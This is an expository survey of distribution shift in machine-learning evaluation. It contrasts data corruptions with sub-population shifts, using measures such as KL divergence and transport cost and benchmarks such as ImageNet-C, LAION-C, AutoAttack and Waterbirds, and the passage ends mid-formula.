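# Data corruptions and sub-population shifts in tests of model robustness

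## Two ways in which data can change after a model is tested

Developers train a machine-learning model on one set of examples and test it on a separate set. The data that the model receives in use often differ from both. This difference, called a distribution shift, is a common reason why a model that did well in testing does badly afterwards. Two kinds of shift occur often, and a model can withstand one but fail under the other. In a data corruption, individual inputs change, as when a microphone picks up traffic, a database rounds its figures, or an attacker edits an image. In a sub-population shift, individual inputs stay the same, but some kinds become more common and others rarer.

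### What a test score takes for granted

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 test cases correctly. To conclude that it will be right about 90% of the time, we have to assume that future cases are independent draws from the same source as the test cases. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this the IID assumption ("independent and identically distributed") and gives some ordinary ways it fails. A company may train a recommender system on users in the United States and then offer it in other countries. An image recogniser trained on photographs may be given paintings. A group that was a small minority in the training data may make up most of the users.

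A larger test set does not protect against a change in the data. A score of 90% on 100 cases has a standard error of three percentage points due to chance, which a developer can reduce by collecting more cases from the same source. If the source then changes, the extra cases only make the estimate more precise for the old population. The resulting failure may also go unnoticed because data in use seldom come with correct answers, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out about hospitals in *Causality matters in medical imaging*.

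A distribution assigns a probability to every possible case, where a case is an input together with its correct answer. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. A loss is the penalty for one prediction, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Risk is the average loss over a distribution, so with 0/1 loss it is the error rate. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish the true risk, which is the average loss over the unknown distribution, from the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the available cases. The empirical risk approaches the true risk as the sample grows, provided the distribution doesn't shift. The reference data are the cases on which developers evaluated the model, and later shifts are measured against them. If there are n reference cases, each has probability 1/n.

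### Changed cases and changed proportions

*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) classifies shifts by whether they change the support of the data distribution. Data corruptions change the support, which in practice means that the observed samples themselves change, while sub-population shifts change only the probabilities.

Street noise in speech recognition is an example of corruption. The speaker's words and the correct transcript stay the same, but the recording is unlike any in the reference data. Such noise can change which system a buyer should choose. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports tests of speech systems under babble, the sound of many people talking at once. On a task of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, Google's Gemini fell from 90.4% accuracy on clean audio to 80.2% when the babble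 was as loud as the speech. A pipeline that transcribed the speech with the recogniser Whisper and then passed the text to a language model lost 2.6 points. Gemini was 2.0 points ahead of the pipeline on clean audio but 5.6 points behind it with the babble.

Corruption can also be deliberate. An adversarial example is an existing input that someone has altered to mislead a model, such as a photograph with small changes to its pixels. Blanchet and colleagues place the gaming of government aid in the same category. Someone who has learned how a household's data affects its aid changes the data, though the household's real circumstances stay the same.

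A change in a hospital's mix of patients is a sub-population shift, though real cases rarely involve only that kind of change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from a widely used program that flags possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and three weeks after, the daily share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses complained of too many. Some of the rise occurred because hospitals cancelled elective surgery and healthier patients stayed away, so sicker patients made up a larger share of the total.

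The departure of healthy patients cannot explain the whole increase, however. There were 953 alerts among 10,159 patients before and 1,363 among 6,634 after. If healthy patients had left and nothing else had changed, there would still have been 953 alerts, a rate of 14% among 6,634 patients. The additional alerts must have come from patients who had newly arrived or become sicker, some of them presumably with a disease that was absent from all earlier data. Wong and colleagues did not measure the program's accuracy, so these alerts may have been correct.

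The two kinds of change are easier to separate in speech. A voice service used mostly by native English speakers might expand to a region where most customers speak English as a second language. The reference data may already include every kind of speaker, in which case only their proportions change. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice systems, has separate tests for the two kinds of change, one with background sounds such as traffic and restaurant chatter and another with speakers grouped by accent.

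In symbols, a population made up of K groups has the distribution

P = π₁P₁ + π₂P₂ + … + π_K P_K,

where P_k describes the cases inside group k and π_k is that group's share. Under sub-population shift, as *ProME* (2026) sets it out for a method of training across groups, the shares may change while each P_k stays fixed. The definition that Blanchet and colleagues use is wider, since it needs no groups. Any change in the weights of the reference cases counts, down to a single case becoming twice as common.

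### Borderline cases

A change in class frequencies, as when a disease becomes more common, is a sub-population shift in which the groups are the classes. Castro and colleagues call it prevalence shift. The usual correction is to weight each case by the ratio of its class's new frequency to its old one. *Available Guardrails* (2026) gives an example from CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, including some it can't handle. These out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official test mixture, so each would get a weight of about 2.9. In a harder test where 30% of requests were out of scope, a policy tuned on the old mixture was right on only 75.3% of the requests it accepted. Exact reweighting brought that back to 93.5%, but the system then accepted fewer than half of all requests. The correction also assumes that each class looks the way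 it did before, so reweighting old scans can't account for a disease that starts to appear differently in the body.

A group absent from the reference data is harder to classify, partly because the literature disagrees about what to call this case. *BREEDS* (2020), a set of image benchmarks, calls it "subpopulation shift". The definition above excludes it, because a group with no cases has no weight to increase. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of shifts found in real applications, likewise puts hospitals outside the training set under a separate heading, domain generalization. "Corruption" does not fit either, since nobody has altered an existing input.

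Some evidence suggests that models also respond differently to corrupted images and unseen subtypes. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares unseen subtypes of familiar classes with artificial image corruptions, each set to a severity that reduced the model's accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. The corruptions lowered the model's confidence by 17.3 points on average, while the new subtypes lowered it by only 9.9. Someone monitoring confidence would therefore get less warning of an unseen subtype than of a corruption that reduced accuracy equally. The comparison covers one network design, ResNet-50, so the size of the gap may differ for others, but it supports treating unseen subtypes as a separate case. An unseen class is worse still, because the classifier has no correct answer available. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only on cats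 and dogs that is shown a fox.

Using a model at a new hospital can change the data in several ways at once. Castro and colleagues describe a program that outlines brain tumours, developed on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla machine and mostly on older patients. Clinics then use it with conventional 1.5-tesla machines on patients of other ages. The difference in image quality can count as either kind of shift, depending on which scans the reference data already include. Brain size and which tumours are common also differ with the patients' ages.

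In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of change in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained models on these records to predict death in hospital within two weeks, and detected shifts between age groups, between academic and community hospitals, and for patients who came from nursing homes. They also detected shifts at one hospital when the number of certain blood tests changed, which is a change in measurement and not directly in who the patients are. Models from academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but models from community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones. Subasri and colleagues suggest that nursing-home admissions, which were more frequent in community hospitals, may partly explain this. Knowing that a model failed at a new hospital is therefore not enough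 to identify which change caused the failure.

Sometimes the correct answer for the same input changes, which belongs to neither family. For example, two clinics may see the same scans in the same proportions but grade them by different rules, so answers that are right in one clinic are wrong in the other. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without further assumptions, and expect that the data may have to be labeled again. Blanchet and colleagues exclude this case because their measure treats a changed label as an infinite change, so any corruption it permits keeps the correct answer. Comparing old inputs with new ones does not help either, because the inputs have not changed. In the experiments of *Available Guardrails*, new labels restored precision to 91.3% after a small shift of this kind, but only by roughly halving the share of requests that the system accepted.

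According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the relation between input and answer are prevalent in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden common causes. For example, two people may have identical entries in a table but different answers because of something nobody recorded. If people like the first become more common, the usual answer for that entry changes, even though no individual's answer has. This is a sub-population shift among hidden groups, but in the table it appears as a change in the relation between input and answer.

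### Two measures of how far data have moved

To say that a model is robust to "small" shifts, we need a way to measure their size. Each of the two families of shift has a standard measure, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), defines both formally.

KL divergence, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler, compares probabilities. For each kind of case, take its new probability p and its old probability q, work out p × ln(p/q), and add up the results. Suppose that the reference data hold two kinds of case, half of each, and that the new data hold 75% of one and 25% of the other. The divergence is

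0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.13.

The KL divergence would be 0 if nothing had changed, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if one of the two equally common kinds had vanished. But if even 1% of the new data belong to a third kind, the divergence is infinite, because q is zero for that kind. KL divergence is therefore a natural measure for sub-population shifts, but it is useless for grading corruptions, since a speck of dust and a blacked-out image would both give an infinite value.

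Transport cost depends on how far probability moves. Kuhn and colleagues describe the old and new distributions as two piles of sand, with a cost for moving a unit of sand between any two places. The transport cost is the lowest total cost of reshaping the old pile into the new one. Suppose the cost per unit is squared distance, which Blanchet and colleagues also use for changes to inputs, and the old distribution has half its probability at 0 on a line and half at 1. If the second point moves from 1 to 1.1, half the probability moves by 0.1, so the transport cost is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. The KL divergence for the same small change is infinite.

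If both points instead stay where they are and the proportions change to 75% and 25%, a quarter of the probability has to move from one point to the other, and the transport cost is 0.25 × 1² = 0.25. If the points were 10 units apart, the same change in proportions would give a transport cost of 25, while the KL divergence would still be 0.13. Transport cost therefore does change with the proportions, but its size depends mostly on how different the groups are.

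### A worked example with 100 cases

Consider a model with 100 reference cases in two groups.

| Group | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| B | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Both | 100 | 10 | 10% |

A case's distance to error is the size of the smallest change to its input that makes the model answer wrongly, and it is zero if the model is already wrong. Of the 90 cases the model gets right, ten have a squared distance to error of 0.5, and the other 80 have one of 4 or more. The people responsible for the model have decided that 20% error would be unacceptable, so the risk threshold, r, is 20%.

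One corruption that reaches the threshold moves each of the ten nearby cases just far enough for the model to get it wrong, which brings the total to 20 errors in 100 cases. The groups keep their sizes, but the support changes because ten new inputs replace ten old ones. Each moved case carries a probability of 0.01, so the transport cost is 10 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05. No set of moves with a lower transport cost reaches the threshold. A twenty-first error would add at least 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, nearly as much as the first ten additional errors together.

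A change of group mix can reach the threshold with every input left alone. If group B makes up a share s of the cases, the error rate is

0.05 × (1 − s) + 0.30 × s = 0.05 + 0.25s,

and this equals 0.20 when s is 0.6. Group B has to grow from 20% of cases to 60%, so that each B case counts three times as much as before and each A case half as much. The KL divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38.

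By the same arithmetic, the change in risk for any two groups is the change in one group's share times the difference between the groups' risks, here 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) extends the analysis to any number of groups and stresses that the direction of a shift matters as well as its size. A shift towards group A would lower the error, to 5% at best, and a shift towards group B could raise it to 30% at most. A large enough corruption, by contrast, could in principle make every answer wrong.

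The two ways to reach 20% have sizes of 0.05, measured in squared distance, and 0.38, measured in KL divergence. Because the units differ, we can't conclude from the smaller number that the model is more fragile to corruption. Combining the two in one measure requires first choosing how much weight to give each.

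## Testing a model on corrupted inputs

To test how a model handles corruption, a tester takes inputs with known answers, alters them, and counts how many the model still gets right. The score depends heavily on how the tester picks the alterations. The tester can apply a standard list of common corruptions, search for the smallest alteration that causes an error, as an attacker would, or draw alterations at random and record how often they cause errors. In one experiment described below, an image classifier kept 95% of its correct answers under random noise and none under a deliberate search.

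### Standard lists of corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known set of corrupted images. It applies 15 types of corruption to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition. Some imitate camera noise or blur, some imitate snow, frost or fog, and others are digital faults such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the aim is to measure how well a model performs on corruptions it has not seen.

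Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates are hard to compare across types. The benchmark therefore divides by the errors of AlexNet, an early image network. For a corruption type c, let E(s,c) be the model's error rate at severity s and A(s,c) AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)],

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7%. Another network, SqueezeNet, scored 104.4%, although it made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs (41.8% against 43.5%). It did worst on JPEG compression, with a corruption error of 134%.

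A model can also lower its mCE by being more accurate in general. Suppose that AlexNet averages 80% error on some corruption and a newer network 60%, so that the newer network's corruption error is 75%. If their error rates on clean images are 44% and 24%, the corruption adds 36 percentage points to both, and the newer network scores better only because it was more accurate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error before taking the ratio and would be 100% in this example. They found that relative robustness changed negligibly from AlexNet to ResNet, even though accuracy improved a great deal. Both versions give the 15 corruption types equal weight, although some may occur more often than others in use.

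ImageNet-C was a reasonable test of unfamiliar corruptions when researchers trained models on ImageNet's own fairly clean photographs. Many newer models are trained on images from across the web, where blur and compression are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a large collection of web images, and easily found images with corruptions similar to those in ImageNet-C. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a model generalises well, or only that it was trained on similar corruptions.

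Their replacement uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another redraws it in bent vertical lines. The other four shift strips of the image sideways, cover it with shapes, cover it with stickers, or alternate light and dark squares across it. The task is to sort images into 16 broad classes. One large model trained on LAION got 99.8% of the clean images right but averaged 57.3% over the distortions. The best of the 58 models tested reached 67.5%, and a ResNet-50 reached 19.9%. The best of 19 human volunteers, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds, scored 55.2%.

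A model may score low on a distortion because it is hard rather than unfamiliar. As further evidence that their distortions are unfamiliar, Li and colleagues used a standard measure of the distance between the features of two image collections. The distance from LAION was about 70 for the new set and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also trained the large model on the new distortions to check that the altered images still held enough information to classify. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. These gains also show how much a model can benefit from seeing a test's corruptions beforehand, which is the suspected reason for high scores on ImageNet-C. Any published list of corruptions can lose its value as a test once those corruptions, or similar ones, enter the training data.

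### Searching for the smallest harmful change

An attacker can tailor the alteration to the model instead of choosing from a list. Adversarial testing imitates this by searching for the nearest adversarial example to each input x. The distance from x to that example is the distance to error, d(x). Testers can measure it by counting the values that changed (ℓ0), adding up the absolute changes (ℓ1), taking the straight-line distance (ℓ2), or taking the largest change to any single value (ℓ∞).

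Once every case has a distance, a curve can describe the whole model. For each allowed size ε, the robust accuracy is

ρ(ε) = the share of cases with d(x) > ε,

that is, the share that no alteration of size ε or less can turn into errors. *Adversarial Frontiers*, by Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), calls this the robustness–perturbation curve.

In the example with 100 cases, ten are already wrong and have a distance of zero, so the curve starts at 90%. It falls to 80% at a distance of about 0.71, because the ten nearest correct cases have a squared distance of 0.5. It stays at 80% at least until ε reaches 2, since the other 80 cases have squared distances of 4 or more. A robust accuracy of 80% is an error rate of 20%, which is the chosen threshold. Pushing the ten nearest correct cases over the boundary therefore reaches the threshold, at the transport cost of 0.05 found in the first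 section.

That figure assumes the distances are known. No formula gives them for a neural network, so testers estimate them with attack algorithms. These algorithms follow the model's gradients, the rates at which its outputs change as each input value changes. A minimum-norm attack moves the input in the direction that most favours a wrong answer. If the model errs, the attack records the alteration and tries again within a smaller radius. If the model answers correctly, the attack widens the radius. After a fixed number of steps, it returns the smallest successful alteration it found.

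Since that alteration does cause an error, the true distance can't be larger, but it may well be smaller. Suppose an attack on the ten nearest cases finds only alterations of size 0.9, when 0.71 would have been enough. At an allowed size of 0.8, the tester would report a robust accuracy of 90%, when the correct figure is 80%. The estimated mean squared alteration needed to reach the threshold would be 10 × 0.81 / 100 = 0.081 instead of 0.05, so the weak attack would make the model look about 60% harder to break.

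Running several attacks and keeping the smallest alteration for each input reduces this error. The usual choice is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that tests a model at one allowed size of alteration. Scionis and colleagues instead started from seven minimum-norm attacks and chose the combinations that lowered the curve most for a given amount of computing. They tried the combinations on 30 image classifiers trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust, and kept 13 aside to check that the combinations worked on new models.

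When alterations were measured by straight-line distance, the largest combination gave a robust accuracy no higher than AutoAttack's for all 13 models, and 1.5 points lower on average. For one ImageNet model the figure fell from 20.3% to 15.5%, so nearly a quarter of the images that withstood AutoAttack were not robust. When alterations were measured by the largest change to any single value, AutoAttack did better by 0.2 points on average. Neither set of attacks always finds the smallest alteration. All seven attacks in the new pool need gradients, so a model whose gradients are hidden, or missing in some parts, may look robust when it isn't.

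Testing at a single allowed size can also mislead because the curves of different models cross. When Scionis and colleagues varied the allowed straight-line distance, 17 of 20 models for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. A buyer who expects slight tampering may therefore prefer a different model than a buyer who expects heavy tampering.

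### How often random noise causes errors

Worst-case tests are poor predictors of how a model handles ordinary noise, because sensor errors aren't chosen to exploit the model's weak points. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the model stays correct when its input is altered at random, with the alteration drawn from a given distribution and kept within an allowed size.

In the earlier example of 100 cases with an allowed size of 1, worst-case accuracy is 80%, because an attacker can reach all ten nearby cases. If random noise pushes each of those ten over the boundary only 2% of the time, expected accuracy is 90 − 10 × 0.02 = 89.8%. If the noise leaned in the harmful direction and succeeded half of the time, expected accuracy would be 85%. Expected accuracy therefore depends on the distribution of the noise, which a tester seldom knows.

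Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, define robustness as the lowest probability of a correct answer over a set of allowed noise distributions, rather than choosing one distribution in advance. The result is at least the worst-case figure and at most the figure for any single distribution in the set. If the set is unrestricted, the result equals the worst-case figure, because the set then includes a distribution that always produces the most harmful alteration.

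To estimate this minimum, they train a small network that describes the noise as a blend of several bell curves. They adjust the blend to cause as many errors as possible while keeping every change within the allowed size. They then draw new noise from the blend and apply it to test images. The table gives the share of initially correctly classified images that a ResNet-18 classifier still got right when each colour value could change by up to 16/255, or about 6% of its range.

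| Image set | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | Worst case (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.5% | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 92.3% | 53.2% | 0.0% |

On Tiny ImageNet, one would expect about 8% of the model's correct answers to become wrong if the noise were Gaussian, but 47% do under the learned noise. The gap is smaller for weaker noise. On CIFAR-10, with noise limited to 4/255, the model keeps 99.7% of its correct answers under uniform noise and 96.8% under the learned noise.

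Like an adversarial attack, the search that Wang and colleagues use may miss a worse case, so their estimate may be too high, although they call it conservative. Their results suggest that this sometimes happens. Noise that may depend on the image includes, as a special case, noise that ignores the image, so allowing the dependence should never raise the minimum. Yet for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 84.2% with noise that could depend on the image and 73.3% with noise that could not. The true minimum for image-dependent noise must be 73.3% or less, so the estimate of 84.2% was at least 10.9 points too high.

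### Faulty sensors

Corruption tests can be used on any input that a tester can alter without changing the right answer. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that predict air pollution, wind-turbine power, readings from an electrical transformer, and road traffic. Each model receives the past 96 hours of sensor data. Because a faulty sensor doesn't change the quantity it measures, the tester corrupts only this history and leaves the future values unchanged.

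The benchmark has eight faults. Four distort the recorded values (drift, weakened signal, noise and spikes), two stretch or compress time, and two remove information, through a sensor stuck at one reading or a gap in the data. Severity varies evenly from harmless to strong, where a gap can cover half of the history. For each fault p, the degradation is

D(p) = average squared error with the fault / average squared error without it,

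so a value of 2 means that the fault doubles the error. A model's overall score is its largest degradation among the eight. The test thus averages over severities, as ImageNet-C does, but takes the worst case over types of fault.

The most accurate forecaster on clean data was often not the best under faults. On road traffic data, PatchTST had the lowest error on clean data but the second-largest degradation of the seven models tested. On wind turbine data, two models slightly beat GRU, a recurrent network, on clean data, but GRU had the lowest degradation and the lowest error under faults.

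A low ratio alone is not enough reason to choose a model either. Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecaster used without further training, had the second-lowest degradation on air pollution and on wind power. But its forecasts from clean inputs on both were no better than repeating the last reading, so they had little accuracy to lose. Windmann and colleagues therefore report the clean error and the error under the worst fault alongside the ratio.

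The most harmful type of fault depends on the task as well as the model. With the transformer data, stuck sensors and gaps were worst when models forecast all seven channels 96 hours ahead. When the models forecast only the oil temperature from the same damaged inputs, distorted values were the worst class of fault for all seven models. Applying a ranking from one forecasting task to another could therefore lead someone to prepare for the wrong fault. The severities are also standard settings that do not reflect how often or how badly real sensors fail. Windmann and colleagues advise checking a model against recorded faults from the system where it will be used.

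### Reworded problems

For language models, the counterpart of a blurred photograph is a question with typing errors or different wording. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that alter single characters, words, whole sentences or meaning. Making sure that the correct answer stays the same is harder with text than with images, because a small edit can turn one question into another.

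*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, by Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), sets out the rules of the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a 2026 competition that applies such tests to models that solve olympiad mathematics. The organisers start from problems that a model always solves and rewrite them in seven ways, including rephrasing, renaming, typing errors and irrelevant additions. They label an answer robust if no kind of rewrite lowers the model's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and spurious if any kind lowers it by 25 points or more. They leave the cases in between unlabeled.

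Six of the seven kinds of change keep the answer the same. The seventh adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the right response is to report that no solution exists. In the organisers' sample, this kind decided the label in 43% of cases, while surface changes such as rewording mattered in 10% or less. These shares come from only seven olympiad problems. If they hold more widely, a "spurious" label mostly means that a model missed a contradiction, and is weak evidence of whether the model can handle rewording. In a separate test with contradictory versions of competition problems, one of the models, Skywork, pointed out the contradiction in none of 274 attempts and gave the original problem's answer in 44% of them.

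Changing the numbers in a problem also changes the answer, but a program can track the change. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract the formula behind each word problem and checked that the formula reproduced the known answer. They then put new numbers into the formula and the text. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the altered version, she sells 30 and then a fifth as many, for a total of 36.

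On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, 732 altered problems passed all checks. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, had solved the original versions of all 732 but solved 87.8% of the altered ones. DeepSeek-R1 solved 80.6% and Gemma4 solved 74.2%. All three models scored above 96% on two sets of shorter and more regular problems.

The losses on GSM8K are probably smaller than these figures suggest. Barker and colleagues measure every model's drop from 100%, but only GPT-OSS is known to have solved all the original problems. Gemma4 had solved 81% of the full original set, so some of its failures may be on problems it couldn't solve even without the corruption. Some of the 12-point drop for GPT-OSS may also be due to chance, because a model whose answers vary from run to run would miss a few of the original problems on a second try.

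### Allowed changes and unchanged answers

In each of these tests, the tester must decide which alterations count. A list makes that decision visible in its entries, while a distance makes it less visible, though it matters just as much. Brightening every value in a 224-by-224 colour photograph by 1% of its range is a barely noticeable change. If size means the largest single change, this is within the limit of about 1.6% that Scionis and colleagues use for ImageNet. However, its straight-line length is about 3.9, which exceeds their limit of 3.0 for that measure. The ranking of models also depends on the measure. One CIFAR-10 classifier came first of 20 by largest single change and 16th by straight-line distance.

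The cost of 0.05 in the running example likewise depends on how the testers measured the inputs. In units half as large, every distance would double and the cost would be 0.20, even though the model had not changed. Costs are comparable between models only if the testers measured the inputs in the same way.

The tests also depend on the correct answer staying the same, or on someone being able to work out the new one. This becomes doubtful as alterations grow. At the highest severity in LAION-C, stickers hide about 92% of the object. Some models still name it correctly, and Li and colleagues suspect that they do so from the visible background. It is debatable whether "dog" is still the right answer for a picture that shows a lawn and almost no dog. If alterations could be any size, an attacker could replace the photograph of a dog with one of a cat, and the test would count the correct answer,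 "cat", as an error. The allowed distance therefore has to stay small enough that the old answers still apply, and only someone who understands the task can judge how small that is.

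## Testing a model on changed group proportions

To test a model on a new mix of cases, a tester changes how much each case counts without changing the inputs. The model needs to run only once on the reference data, because the tester can calculate the risk for any other mix from the recorded losses. The meaning of the result depends on which cases must gain or lose weight together. If the tester knows the groups, the calculation is simple arithmetic. If not, the tester can search for the most harmful mix, but a search that can reweight cases too freely reveals little more than the model's error rate.

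### Known groups

Suppose that the reference data fall into K groups and that the model's risk in group k is R_k. If the groups' new shares are s₁ to s_K, and the cases inside each group stay as they were, the new risk is

R = s₁R₁ + s₂R₂ + … + s_K R_K.

In the example with 100 cases, the model's error rate reached 20% when group B grew to 60% of cases. If the groups had equal shares of the cases, the model would be right 82.5% of the time. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this figure the adjusted accuracy.

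Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy in the group where it does worst, here 70% in group B. Accuracy on any mix of known groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it is lowest when the mix contains only the worst group, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) show in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

Sagawa and colleagues also made Waterbirds, a standard test for this kind of shift, by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so a model can do well by relying on the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. On a test set with the same proportions, a model that misclassified every waterbird on land would lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an average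 accuracy of 97.3% but only 60.0% on its worst group.

To measure the rare groups well, Sagawa and colleagues put half of the test birds of each type on each background. They then used the formula above to calculate the average for the original mix. The choice of mix matters when comparing published averages. For ordinary training on the same data, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports a higher worst-group accuracy (64.9%) but a lower average (90.7%), probably because the two averages weight the groups differently.

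Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy can also favour different models. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. A network given ordinary training with a strong penalty on large weights averaged 95.8% accuracy but got 37.8% in its worst group. Another network, trained to minimise the loss in its worst group, averaged 93.5% but got 86.7% in its worst group.

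In text, the usual example is CivilComments, where a model must recognise toxic online comments. Its 16 standard groups are defined by which identity a comment mentions and whether it is toxic. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a classifier that did worst on harmless comments mentioning Black people. It got 44.0% of them right and marked the rest as toxic. If such comments became more common on a site, the classifier would wrongly flag more of them, even though the comments themselves had not changed.

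The same work gives a Waterbirds model's accuracy as 97.3% for landbirds on land and 56.5% for waterbirds on land. If waterbirds make up a share s of the photographs taken on land, the formula gives an accuracy of 97.3 − 40.8s percent on those photographs. At a land site where half of the birds were waterbirds, the model would be right 76.9% of the time.

The group accuracies used in this calculation are estimates, and they are imprecise for small groups. In the running example, group B has only 20 cases, so its error rate of 30% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If the true rate were 40%, total error would reach 20% when group B made up 43% of cases. If it were 20%, total error would reach 20% only if every case were in group B. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found the same difficulty with small groups of patients.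 It also points out that the best achievable score can differ between groups, so a low score may mean that a group is hard to predict rather than that the model fits it poorly.

The formula also assumes that the mix of cases within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this assumption by changing the make-up of minority groups, for example the mix of bird species within a Waterbirds group. The worst-group accuracy of one training method fell by about 34.7%, although the method had done slightly better than its rivals on the original data. Dividing the groups more finely would reveal such a change, but each group would contain fewer cases.

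### Groups that nobody has defined

A model may work worst for people who share a combination of attributes that nobody thought to check. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives an example from the dosing of warfarin, a blood thinner. A dosing model's error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone.

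Their method doesn't need a list of groups. The tester chooses the attributes Z that may define a group, such as age and race, and the smallest share α of the data that a group may have. Let μ(Z) be the average loss for cases with attributes Z. The worst-case risk is

W(α) = the average of μ(Z) over the share α of cases where μ(Z) is highest.

In finance, the same quantity is called conditional value-at-risk. In the running example, let Z be the group label. With α at 20%, the worst sub-population is group B, so W is 30%. With α at 30%, the worst sub-population must also include some of group A, so W falls to 21.7%.

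A tester who is unsure which α to use can instead set a maximum acceptable risk and find the smallest α for which W(α) stays within it. For a maximum of 20%, this α is one third, because a third of the data is just enough to hold all of group B and two thirds as many cases from group A, the same 60:40 mix as before. Any sub-population defined by these labels that makes up at least a third of the reference data therefore has an error rate of 20% or less. A smaller α is better because the guarantee then covers smaller sub-populations.

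With many attributes, there may be only one case for each combination, so the tester has to estimate μ(Z). Li, Namkoong and Xia split the data and train a second model on one part to predict the first model's loss from Z. On the other part, they select the cases with the highest predicted losses and average those predictions. They then add the average difference between actual and predicted loss in the selected cases, so that the second model's mistakes don't carry over into the estimate of W. Finally, they swap the parts and average the results.

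The smallest group size to protect, α, is a judgement that depends on the application. For warfarin dosing, Li, Namkoong and Xia set α to 5%, the share of the rarest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. They let all the recorded patient features define groups and compared four kinds of model on 4,788 patients. Even on the worst 5%, a plain linear model did about as well as the more complex ones, which is a reason to prefer it. But every model did badly on the worst 5%, with losses up to six times the average.

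They also tested whether the method helps to choose a model for later data. Four networks classified land use in satellite images, and all were right on 59% to 61% of images from before 2013. One of them, DenseNet IRM, had the lowest average loss, but the lowest worst-case risk belonged to a network built on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP network got 56% right and the others 51% to 53%. On images from Africa, where all four did worst, it got 38% and the others 31% to 33%. Choosing by worst-case risk would therefore have picked the best of the four without any later images. One comparison of four networks is limited evidence, especially since CLIP was already known to perform well on new data.

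### The smallest harmful change in the mix

Instead of fixing the size of a group, a tester can fix the unacceptable result and ask how far the mix must move to produce it. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, do this for statistical findings, such as the slope of a regression line. They look for the reweighted data closest to the original, measured by KL divergence, for which the slope is zero. The s-value is

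s = exp(−KL),

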